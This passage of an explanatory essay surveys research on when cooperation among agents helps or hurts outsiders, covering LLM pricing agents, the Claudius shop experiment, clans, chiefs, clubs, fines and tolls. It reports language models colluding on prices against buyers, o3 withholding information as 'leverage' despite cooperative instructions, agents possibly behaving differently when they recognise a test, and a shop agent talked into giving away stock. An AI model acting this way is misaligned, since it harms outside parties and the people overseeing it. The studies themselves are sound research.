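In all the simulations above, everyone affected by the agents' choices is a player, but pricing simulations also include buyers, who have no say in what the sellers do. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models set prices for competing firms. Each model was given both firms' past prices and its own sales, and was instructed to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion, and the models could communicate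 only through their prices.

Prices quickly settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above. With instructions that repeated the importance of long-term profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. A later version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

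Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the models' reasoning about avoiding price wars. They stopped a simulation, replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run, and let it continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. The models also tended to answer a rival's low price with low prices for several periods, so undercutting a rival was likely to bring retaliation. The same kind of threat keeps selfish players cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The sellers reciprocated without being instructed to care about each other's profit.

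Suppose five buyers value a product at 11, 9, 7, 5 and 3, and each unit costs 1 to make. If competition pushes the price down to 1, all five buy and gain 30 between them, while the sellers make no profit. If the sellers cooperate to hold the price at 7, they sell three units for a profit of 18, the most they can make at any single price, and the buyers gain only 6. Cooperation benefits the sellers but lowers total welfare from 30 to 24, because two people who would have paid more than the product costs to make no longer buy it. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) makes the general point that colluding firms supply less, which lowers efficiency as well as moving money from buyers to sellers.

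*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, in which sellers using Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, also learned to charge more than competitive prices. Those programs needed long and expensive training, which language models don't need before they start setting prices. Language models can also collude by dividing a market between them, as sellers did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when they chose how much of several products to supply.

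Outsiders can also suffer when agents are not competing. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents with separate tasks helped one another outside the agreed procedure, sometimes harming absent parties.

### When agents help too little

Other simulations had poor outcomes because the agents cooperated too little. In public goods experiments by Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), cited in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), reasoning models were more likely to free ride. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens, and the pot grew by 60% before the group shared it. Agents running Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary language model, contributed about 18.7 tokens on average, while those running the reasoning model o1-mini contributed about 5.4. At those averages,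 leaving aside rewards and fines, each agent ends up with about 31 tokens in the first case and 23 in the second.

Agents in these experiments could also join a version of the game with punishments and rewards. The cooperative models usually joined it and relied mainly on rewards. Their groups therefore avoided the problem Hwang and Bowles described, in which goodwill weakens the punishment a group depends on.

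Yadav and colleagues tested agents that, unlike free riders in a public goods game, had nothing to gain by withholding help. Ten copies of the same model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent lost nothing by sending a copy of anything it knew, and all the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. A simple program that always asked for what it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks.

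Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50%, while the more capable o3 completed only 17%. Across all eight models in the study, general ability did not predict performance in either direction, so the answer to the question in the paper's title is generally no.

To test whether a model was unwilling to cooperate or unable to, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, which showed that it could ask for information and finish tasks. When a program made all the requests, and o3 only had to answer them and submit finished work, o3 reached 15%. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. One note described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", though the task did not require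 bargaining.

Unwillingness is harder to separate from incompetence in o3-mini. In the ordinary version, it answered about 95% of requests and achieved half the maximum result, but it achieved only 17% of the maximum when a program made the requests. Automating the requests seems to have changed its behaviour as well as isolating part of it.

Paying agents a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information they shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about 100 tasks. Spelling out the best procedure almost doubled GPT-5 mini's output. In this setting, a more helpful agent is better for everyone because nobody is outside the group, sharing information doesn't use it up, and nobody can exploit an agent that shares it.

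### Greater sophistication is a different change

The results for o3 and o1-mini suggest that cleverer agents may cooperate less. Some research also finds that cleverer agents can make collective outcomes worse, a finding that people could easily mistake for evidence about cooperativeness.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a charging station, that could serve between one and six of them at a time. If the resource could serve every agent that tried to use it, the agents that tried gained a point and the others lost one. If too many tried, the scores were reversed. The simplest agents were identical and chose at random. Johnson then added different language models, learning from past results, and the ability to form groups with similar agents.

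These additions generally increased overloads when the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, and reduced them when it could serve more. With a capacity of one, the most sophisticated agents overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, while the simplest agents, each trying to use it with a probability of one in seven, would overload it about 26% of the time. With a capacity of five, the simplest agents would overload it about 36% of the time, and the most sophisticated almost never did.

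Johnson helped the simplest agents by setting their probability of trying for the resource to match its capacity. More importantly, none of the additions made agents care more or less about one another. An agent that held back gained a point whenever the others overloaded the resource, so holding back was not generous. The experiment therefore shows that sophistication can harm a group, but it provides no evidence about the effect of making agents kinder.

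These models were tiny by current standards. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with larger commercial models and found that they often did worse than coin flips, and that more capable agents caused more failures.

Agents can also leave capacity unused because they all reason in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), every agent received correct evidence that a resource could now serve more of them. Their choices were still correlated, so the group wasted part of the new capacity. Giving all the agents the same extra information did not make their choices more independent, but giving each agent something different could help. In another task, agents shared a collective loss and knew how many of them should take part. Agents with the same identifier still all made the same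 choice, whereas private random numbers brought the group close to the result of independent choices. Like the two identical self-driving taxis, these agents needed a way to act differently, which caring more about the group would not have provided.

### Personas, familiar games and tests

An instruction to be altruistic only weakly predicts what an agent will do. Willis and colleagues tested their public goods programs on every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short game. The "collective" programs from Claude and GPT cooperated about two thirds of the time, and those from Gemini 39% of the time. Many of these programs were reciprocators, which cooperated only if enough others had done so. "Collective" and "selfish" groups therefore differ in altruism, reciprocity and readiness to follow instructions. Separating these factors would require measuring each agent's behaviour first,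 as Carpenter and colleagues did with students.

Many of the games are famous, so a model may also repeat a well-known answer instead of working one out. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance of a match ending partly to make memorised answers less useful, and Gupta and colleagues hid the payoff formula for a similar reason. These precautions only reduce the problem. Payne and Alloui-Cros's models sometimes identified the classic strategy they were facing, which helps in a tournament but may not be possible outside one.

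Agents' generosity in a game may also be partly a performance. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), agents in arbitrarily named groups divided ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. When agents could not keep any points, many strongly favoured their own group based on its name alone. When they could keep points, this favouritism fell from a median of about 6 points to about 2 in the twelve models that had shown it most strongly. Rewording the instructions in plain prose eliminated another effect in some smaller models. Chen cites a review by Zhou and colleagues, which found that 90% of studies of language-model societies broke at least one basic principle of valid research.

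An agent that recognises a test may likewise behave as it expects the tester to want, and cooperate less when real money or work is at stake. Its explanations may not reveal whether it is doing this. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's private notes may justify a choice after the fact rather than produce it.

Most of the models in these simulations are also old or small, and newer ones can behave differently. In Chen's experiments, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points almost equally between the groups in nearly every case, even after ten rounds. But GPT-6 Astra took sides when Chen gave it an invented history in which each group had favoured its own members, so its fairness depended on the behaviour it was shown.

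## Records from communities, markets and deployed systems

Researchers can't rerun a town's history with kinder inhabitants, so outside models and laboratories they have to compare places, firms or periods that already differ in how much people cooperate. These usually differ in other ways too. Researchers can count clubs, meetings and discounts, but they seldom know how altruistic anyone was.

### Clans and courts

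A group whose members trust one another needs courts and written contracts less. If that trust keeps people from building such institutions, they may be worse off later, when they want to deal with strangers. This would be an example of crowding out, where one support for cooperation weakens another.

Greif and Tabellini's *Cultural and Institutional Bifurcation* compares how people cooperated in China and medieval Europe. In China, people cooperated through clans, hierarchical groups of relatives in which cooperation depended mainly on moral ties and reputation. In Europe the main example is the city, where people cooperated with non-relatives and relied more on outside enforcement, though morality and reputation mattered there too. Fondazione Pirelli, describing a later book by Greif, Tabellini and the historian Joel Mokyr, notes that organisations outside the state provided similar services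 in both places, such as education, worship and dispute resolution. Europeans, with weaker family ties, formed guilds and universities for these purposes.

Loyalty within a group makes agreements easier to enforce, which helps the group act together. Greif and Tabellini (2017), in *The clan and the corporation*, add that positive feedback keeps such groups going. That persistence could make the loyalty harmful. Suppose ten traders could run a court for 30 a year. With it, each would earn 10 by trading with strangers, leaving 70 in total after paying for the court. If they trust their relatives enough to earn 8 each by trading within the clan, they make 80 and are better off without a court. Now suppose long-distance trade grows, and each could earn 20 from strangers. With a court, the group would make 170 after paying for it, so a clan that still trades only with relatives gives up 90 a year.

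The comparison covers only two civilisations, so it can't show how much clan loyalty reduced the demand for courts. Political differences may explain some of the contrast, since China had a unified state for much of the period, while Europe had many competing rulers, some of whom let cities govern themselves. The causation may also run the other way, if people relied on their relatives because the courts served them badly.

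### Village charters and paid guards

Villages in Trentino, in the Italian Alps, illustrate the choice between informal and formal cooperation. From about 1200 until Napoleon abolished the practice around 1800, many of them adopted written charters to prevent overuse of common pastures. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, draws on economist Marco Casari's study of more than two hundred of these villages. The charters barred members from selling their grazing rights and required a large majority to admit a newcomer, so villagers could expect to deal with the same families for generations. Villages also held compulsory meetings and appointed guards, who kept a third of each fine.

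Small villages and those in the remotest valleys were less likely to adopt a charter, as we would expect if informal cooperation displaces formal institutions, but nothing suggests that going without one hurt them. Neighbours who could already watch one another had less to gain from paying guards. The guards also collected most of their fines from trespassers, and a remote valley probably had fewer of those.

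Guala mainly disputes the theory that cooperation depends on people who punish free riders even at a loss to themselves, as volunteers do in the laboratory. He accepts the experiments but doubts that real communities work this way. He thinks they mostly use sanctions that are coordinated, paid for, or only a small burden on the punisher.

If he is right, the models in which altruism weakens punishment apply to fewer communities than they might seem to. In Hwang and Bowles's model, goodwill does harm by reducing the resentment that makes people punish, but a paid guard has a reason to punish without resentment. Suppose a guard fines a neighbour 9, keeps 3 and passes 6 to the village. If he weighs everyone else's payoff half as much as his own, he counts a gain of 3 for himself and 3 for the village against a loss of 4.5 for the neighbour, so he still prefers to impose the fine. The same holds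 at any altruism level below 1, because a fine moves money without destroying it. A guard who cared about the neighbour but not about the rest of the village might still choose not to impose the fine.

Communities without guards can punish people with little burden on any one member by acting together. Guala retells a story from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull about a band of Mbuti hunters in central Congo, who drove animals into a long line of nets. A man named Cephu secretly moved his net in front of the others and caught the first animal. The others mocked him and held a meeting, where one of them suggested that he leave if he was too important to hunt on equal terms. Cephu's few families could not hunt efficiently alone, so he apologised, and the band took all his meat and ate it. Nobody had to confront him alone, and nothing was wasted. One man later brought Cephu's family some food,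 which suggests that kindness and punishment can coexist, though Cephu's clan eventually left the band.

The anthropologist Polly Wiessner examined 171 episodes of punishment among the bushmen of Botswana. She estimated that 8% had bad consequences for the punishers, but Guala objects that she counted broken friendships and the loss of a group member among these. Physical fights occurred in only 2% of the episodes, and none led to serious injury. People have good reason to avoid fights, because in the few laboratory experiments that allow revenge, players retaliated against about a quarter of the punishments, and total earnings were among the lowest in any public goods experiment.

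Guala acknowledges that precise figures on what punishers lose are scarce. Anthropologists may also see little harsh punishment because the threat of it is enough to deter people. Historians know most about village institutions that lasted, so the record may leave out communities that tried guards and meetings and failed.

### Chiefs and civic life in Sierra Leone

A community can also cooperate a great deal for the benefit of whoever is in charge. In 1896 British officials made paramount chiefs the sole local authorities in the interior of Sierra Leone, and only members of recognised ruling families could become chief. Local notables elect each chief for life. The number of ruling families in a chiefdom ranges from one to twelve.

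Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2013), in *Chiefs*, reasoned that a chief whose family has more rivals must govern better to keep power. They interviewed elders in all 149 chiefdoms, checked the accounts against archives where they could, and compared the number of ruling families with census and survey data. The table compares the quarter of chiefdoms with the most ruling families (7.7 on average) to the quarter with the fewest (1.8). The last two rows follow from their estimates of how participation changes with the number of families.

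| | Difference where there are more ruling families |
|---|---|
| Literacy | about 7 percentage points higher |
| Work outside agriculture | 2.3 points higher |
| Moderate or severe anaemia in young children | 13 points lower |
| Attendance at community meetings | about 12 points lower |
| Joining in to clear roads | about 12 points lower |

People in the chiefdoms with the fewest ruling families went to more meetings and did more unpaid work together, but they were poorer and less educated. They also expressed more respect for authority. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that powerful chiefs have taken control of civic life. A chief can use a meeting to tell people what to do, and villagers who need land or favours have reason to attend. One paramount chief told the researchers that people in his chiefdom voted as he directed in national elections.

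The number of ruling families might reflect an older advantage. Acemoglu and colleagues found no clear link between the number of families and tax assessments from around 1900, their best measure of early wealth. Chiefdoms with more families were slightly closer to the railway and the main towns, but adjusting for geography made little difference to the results on education. They also considered whether villagers organise to restrain a powerful chief, and rejected this because the same villagers viewed the chief's authority more favourably. That is reasonable, although people who depend on a chief may not tell a stranger what they think of him.

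Another possible explanation is that villagers cooperate out of need. Where a chief neglects the roads, they have to clear the roads themselves, and they would be worse off if they stopped.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' account, the lack of competition among families causes both the poverty and the busy civic life, so these findings don't show that cooperation made anyone poorer. If villagers cooperated less but the chief kept the same powers, they might be no better off. The study is better evidence against using attendance and volunteering as signs of a healthy community.

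### Clubs and the Nazi Party

*Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) found that people tended to join the Nazi Party at higher rates in German towns with more civic associations per head. The study counted associations, including singing, hiking and chess clubs, in 229 towns and cities in the 1920s and compared the counts with a sample of party membership records. Some writers have instead explained the rise of the Nazis by the weakness of German civic life, which they argue left isolated people open to demagogues.

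Between January 1925 and January 1933, about 35 people per 1,000 joined the Nazi Party in towns with more associations than the median, 27% more than the roughly 28 per 1,000 in other towns. Satyanath and colleagues think clubs helped members spread the party's message and win trust. In line with this, each existing party member led to more new ones in cities where clubs were common.

Religion, city size and the share of industrial workers affected both club life and support for the Nazis, so Satyanath and colleagues adjusted for all three. They also looked for differences in club life that arose long before the party existed. German states restricted associations until the revolution of 1848, and the way they lifted the restrictions varied from place to place. Towns where clubs took hold early tended to keep them. Satyanath and colleagues used the number of clubs in the 1860s to predict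 the number in the 1920s, and the predicted number was also strongly linked to joining the party. Towns that sent delegates to the left-wing Democratic Congresses of 1848 also had more clubs later, so an old sympathy with Nazi ideas is unlikely to explain why clubs were common in these towns.

Satyanath and colleagues found that only the Nazis gained where there were more clubs. If a local habit of joining groups had lasted from the 1860s to the 1930s and filled both clubs and parties, other parties should have gained there as well.

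The link also disappeared in German states with more stable governments, so what spread through clubs depended on the political setting. If people in towns with many clubs had joined the party at the same rate as people in the other towns, it would have had roughly 12% fewer entrants across both groups of towns, assuming the groups had equal populations. We can't infer from this whether Hitler would have failed to take power.

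People join singing clubs for company, so the study concerns social ties more than altruism. Club members may well have gained from those ties. The terrible losses fell largely on people the party excluded or attacked, so any measure of collective welfare that leaves them out would miss the harm.

### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting one another

Pricing software gives a more ordinary case of cooperation at outsiders' expense. The simulated sellers described earlier learned to avoid price wars. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same behaviour among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

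The researchers didn't know which stations used the software, so they had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in four measures:

- how often a station changed its price each day;
- how fast it reacted to rivals;
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
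- how it responded to local weather.

They counted a station as a user of the software if its largest breaks in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, which fits the timing of the software's release.

Stations that adopt new software may already be better run or face different conditions. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that headquarters help with the expense. By this estimate, adoption raised margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, by about 15%. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all the stations adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had.

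This pattern is the best evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped managers predict demand, a station without rivals should have benefited too. Where all the stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Fast matching leaves a station little reason to cut its price. If undercutting brings in an extra 240 a day until the rival responds, the station gains 240 when the response takes a day and only 10 when it takes an hour.

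The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. In an earlier version of the paper, Assad and her co-authors put the rises at 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. The method would also give misleading results if brands that encouraged the software changed something else about their pricing at the same time. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the brands or software firms. They also don't know whether competing stations used the same program. A shared program could coordinate their prices.

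A 40% rise in margin is also much smaller than a 40% rise in price. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for 1.60 euros, a 40% rise in its margin adds about 3 cents to the price. Most drivers will pay that and buy nearly as much fuel as before, so the stations gain much of what drivers lose. Total welfare falls only to the extent that people give up journeys worth more to them than the fuel costs to supply. Drivers clearly lose, but the study doesn't establish how much total welfare falls.

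As with the simulated sellers, none of this required the software to care about rival stations.

### Roads that cities closed

The usual real-life examples of Braess's paradox are reports of road closures. According to the standard story, new roads in central Stuttgart failed to relieve congestion until the city closed part of one in 1969. In April 1990 New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day, and traffic reportedly flowed better than usual. Seoul tore down an elevated highway over the Cheonggyecheon stream between 2003 and 2005 without the gridlock many had feared.

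All three stories have other possible explanations. Earth Day fell on a Sunday in 1990, and people who had heard about the closure could stay away. Seoul reorganised its bus network in 2004, while the highway was coming down. A closure can also leave travel times unchanged because some people stop travelling. Suppose 4,000 drivers split evenly between two narrow roads, and each road takes 20 minutes to drive when it carries 2,000 cars. If the city closes one road and half the drivers stay at home, the rest still take 20 minutes. A traffic engineer who measured only speed would find no harm, even though 2,000 people no longer made the trip.

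Good evidence for the paradox would require data on the same people making the same journeys before and after a road closure, and on similar roads that stayed open. Youn and Jeong came closer to this with simulations of real city networks, in which blocking certain streets reduced delays for a fixed number of drivers. But they assumed that drivers choose routes as the model predicts, so they did not observe real drivers saving time.

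In these cases the city changes the network but not the drivers, so even a perfect example would show only that selfish drivers can misuse an extra road. In the earlier example of a shortcut from town A to town B, altruistic drivers would have a slightly shorter average journey with the shortcut than without it, so the case for closing it depends on drivers being selfish. No known road closure tests whether a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers slows traffic.

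### A shop that gave too many discounts

Deployed AI agents offer more direct evidence about being too accommodating, because people can read what the agents wrote as they made decisions. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees.

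Customers talked the agent into giving them many discount codes, and it gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also offered employees 25% off. When one employee pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. A 25% discount turns a modest profit into a loss, because an item that costs 8 and normally sells for 10 then brings in only 7.50.

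Anthropic did not give a separate figure for the discounts. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought many metal cubes and, without checking, priced them below what it had paid. Some mistakes had nothing to do with generosity. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

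A discount transfers money from the shop to the customer, but a sale can leave the two worse off overall if the customer values the item at less than the shop paid for it. Suppose the agent buys a cube for 100 and sells it for 60 to someone who would enjoy it only as much as 70 in cash. The customer gains 10 and the shop loses 40, so together they are 30 worse off. Presents that cost more than they are worth to the recipient create the same problem. A shop that keeps making such sales will eventually close and stop serving its customers.

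Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, research suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions also required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Quoted prices and waiting times rose, but weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic considered the required checks among the most effective changes.

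A second agent, introduced as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so the shop still gave up revenue in other ways. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic suspects the shop made money despite the chief executive.

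Anthropic also handed the shop to *Wall Street Journal* reporters, who were freer to cause trouble. They persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from training them to be helpful, which led them to decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This would explain why refunds and credits replaced the lost discounts. But Anthropic did not run the shop with the same model without this training. It also changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, while employees grew tired of asking for deals, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Better information about costs would help a shopkeeper whether it was generous or selfish.

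## Changing the agents or changing the rules

Anthropic's shopkeeping agent lost less money once its instructions required it to check costs before quoting a price. Political writers made the general case for relying on rules instead of character long before software agents existed. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorses their maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. The designer should then arrange offices and checks so that this interest leads each man to serve the public. On this view, citizens who depend on their rulers' goodwill have no security.

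Hume found it strange that the maxim of presuming everyone a knave could be true in politics but "false in fact", since most people aren't knaves. He explained that honour usually restrains people, but party members win their friends' approval for whatever helps the party and soon stop caring what opponents think. They will therefore go further for the party than for themselves. He added that because a senate decides by majority, a self-interested majority can make the whole body act as if it had no honest members. Hume's case for planning against knaves thus rests partly on the harm people do when they cooperate only with their own side.

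### A subsidy that makes kindness unnecessary

Hwang and Bowles, who model how altruism can weaken punishment, concede that a suitable subsidy would make punishment unnecessary if whoever paid it knew what everyone contributed. In the earlier group of ten, a selfish member who faces no punishment contributes only 0.3. A subsidy of 0.7 per unit raises her return on each unit from 0.3 to 1, enough to make her contribute fully. A fixed levy of 0.7 on every member would fund the subsidy.

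The table gives each member's payoff under three rules, using Hwang and Bowles's formulas and the same strength of reciprocity as before (λ = 0.4).

| Rule | No altruism | Altruism of 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can punish | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Members can punish one another | 1.38 | 0.86 |
| Subsidy funded by an equal levy | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The same increase in altruism raises welfare when nobody can punish, lowers it when members can punish one another, and makes no difference when there is a subsidy. Changing the rules also has a larger effect than changing the agents. Introducing the subsidy adds more than 1.1 to anyone's payoff, while the extra altruism changes it by about 0.5 at most.

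Hwang and Bowles consider the point trivial, because a group that could use any mechanism it liked would have no public goods problem. In practice, somebody has to measure each contribution, collect the levy and pay out the money. Under Hume's maxim, the rules must assume that this person is also self-interested and would keep the money if they could.

Hume didn't rely entirely on rules. He observed that the House of Commons could have taken all the crown's powers by refusing it money, and that no formal check prevented this. The Commons held back because most members had something to gain from the crown, which had many offices to give away. Hume added that the crown also needed help from the "honest and disinterested part of the house".

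### Fines for late parents

Rules are usually incomplete, and adding a penalty to an incomplete rule can make behaviour worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four o'clock, but their contracts didn't mention what would happen if parents came late. A teacher simply waited with the child. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, the researchers had six centres, chosen at random, announce a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for a delay of at least ten minutes. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week:

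| | First 4 weeks | Next 12 weeks | Last 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In Gneezy and Rustichini's main model, the fine increased lateness by reducing parents' fear of a worse penalty. At first, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have excluded their child. The fine gave them reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst they would face. This would explain why lateness rose over several weeks, as parents tested the limits, and why it stayed high after the fine ended. People often cite the study as evidence that fines crowd out goodwill, because parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting could now feel that they had paid for the time, but the model doesn't need this change in feeling.

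A follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), recorded each family's delays at ten centres. Lateness again rose with the fine, and it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was larger among families that had already been late more often, so it did not come mainly from the most punctual parents becoming less punctual.

More lateness didn't necessarily lower total welfare while the fine lasted. Parents rarely came more than half an hour late, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a teacher's half-hour was worth perhaps 10 shekels at most. A parent who deliberately came late and paid the 10-shekel fine presumably valued the extra time at least that much. The teachers still lost out, because the centre's owner kept the money. Once the fine was gone, parents could keep a teacher waiting for an errand worth only 2 shekels to them, which lowers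 total welfare.

Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a very large one to stop parents from coming late. When a French city fined late parents, lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. That fine depended on the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could still exclude a child as a last resort. The city also explained to parents how their lateness affected the staff.

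### Threats that look greedy

Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, tested the effect of sanctions on goodwill more directly, with 238 students in Bonn. An investor and a trustee each started with 10 units of money. The investor could send some to the trustee and request an amount back. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee then decided how much to return. In one version, the investor could also commit to fining the trustee 4 units for returning less than the requested amount.

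| | Share of the tripled money returned | Investor's earnings | Trustee's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine available | 40.6% | 11.3 | 21.8 |
| Investor threatened a fine | 30.3% | 9.2 | 22.4 |
| Investor chose not to threaten one | 47.6% | 13.8 | 23.5 |

A purely selfish trustee would return nothing without a fine and up to 4 units to avoid one, so the threat should have increased the amount returned. Its effect depended on how much the investor asked for. When the request would leave the investor earning no more than the trustee, the threat lowered the returned share from 43% to 35%, which could be due to chance. When the request would leave the investor earning more, the threat lowered the share from 60% to 22%. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that sanctions seen as greedy destroy goodwill, while sanctions seen as fair mostly leave it intact.

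Investors chose whether to make the threat, and those who did also sent less money. Fehr and Rockenbach adjusted for this and still found that the threat reduced returns by about 4.6 units. A lower return leaves more money with the trustee but doesn't change the pair's total. Joint earnings averaged about 33.5 among all the pairs in which the investor could threaten a fine, compared with 33.1 when no fine was available. The experiment shows that sanctions can reduce goodwill, but not that the option to use them made the pairs poorer.

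Investors may also threaten fines for reasons other than money. Fehr and Rockenbach showed 50 new investors how earlier trustees had responded, and 34 of these investors threatened a fine anyway. They apparently wanted to punish cheats even if it lowered their own earnings.

### Tolls that some drivers ignore

The standard economic remedy for congestion is to charge drivers a toll equal to the cost of the delay they cause others. Brown describes this as a way to induce artificial altruism. If all drivers trade time for money at the same known rate, the toll produces the best possible traffic on any network. If some drivers ignore the toll, it can do the same harm as partial altruism, for the same reason.

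In the earlier example with the bridge and the tunnel, a toll on the bridge gives drivers who cannot use the tunnel the same reason to leave the bridge as altruism did. If the other drivers ignore the toll, perhaps because their employers pay it, the average journey can again rise from 1 hour to 1.5 hours. If everyone responds to the toll, the other drivers stay in the tunnel and the average remains 1 hour.

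A mechanism can therefore also be only partly adopted, but it may be easier to apply to everyone than a change in the agents. A city can charge every car a toll, but it can't make every driver care about the others. It can also withdraw the toll quickly if traffic gets worse.

Tolls can even remove the problem of drivers having different levels of altruism, provided that all of them respond to the toll and the revenue benefits other people. In the earlier notation, a driver on a road with delay *ℓ*(*x*) adds *xℓ*′(*x*) to other people's delay and pays a toll of the same value. With altruism level *α*, that driver's cost is

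*ℓ*(*x*) + *xℓ*′(*x*) + *α*[*xℓ*′(*x*) − *xℓ*′(*x*)].

The first term is the driver's own delay and the second is the toll. The bracket contains the delay to other people minus the toll revenue they receive. The difference is zero, so selfish and altruistic drivers choose the same route. If the city wasted the revenue, they would behave differently again.

### People who choose to live with sanctions

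Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose their own rules in a public goods game. Their 84 participants played in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, every person joined a community with or without sanctions, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Each community's contributions grew by 60% before its members shared them equally. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the community with sanctions could use to reward or punish one another. They could pay 1 token to add 1 to someone's earnings or to take away 3.

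| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing sanctions | 37% | 93% |
| Contribution with sanctions | 13.0 | 19.3 |
| Contribution without sanctions | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Earnings with sanctions | 39.2 | 51.4 |
| Earnings without sanctions | 44.3 | 41.9 |

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. By the last round, most participants at every site chose sanctions, and those who did contributed much more than the others. The results met all the criteria for a successful replication at five sites. At the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings could have been due to chance, and only 64% of the Oxford participants chose sanctions.

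By the last round, only six of the 84 participants were still in the community without sanctions, and they may have been the most determined free riders, which makes comparing the two communities in that round less informative. A better measure is the average contribution of all 84, whichever community they chose. It rose from about 9 tokens in the first round to about 18 in the last, and average earnings rose from about 42 to 51, out of a possible 52.

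In the first four rounds of the original experiment, people with sanctions earned about 6 tokens less per round than people without them. After the fifth round they earned about 6 more, so they needed roughly four of these later rounds to make up the earlier shortfall. This delay may help explain why punishment did so much harm in the Russian experiments, where participants played only one round with it.

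Sanctions also worked, although most people left the punishing to others. About 22% of high contributors punished in the original experiment, and between 16% and 30% did in the replications. An institution of this kind needs only some people who are willing to enforce its rules, but it needs them to punish people who don't cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008) that people in many places punish those who do cooperate. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against assuming that their own result holds in places with different cultural traditions.

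### Contracts between selfish programs

A binding contract can make selfish agents cooperate without anyone volunteering to punish. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which every payoff is 3 lower than in the cap game. In terms of caps, the contract requires a player who keeps a cap to transfer 1.5 in payoff to the other player. If both players keep their caps, the transfers cancel out.

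| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Bill keeps** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |
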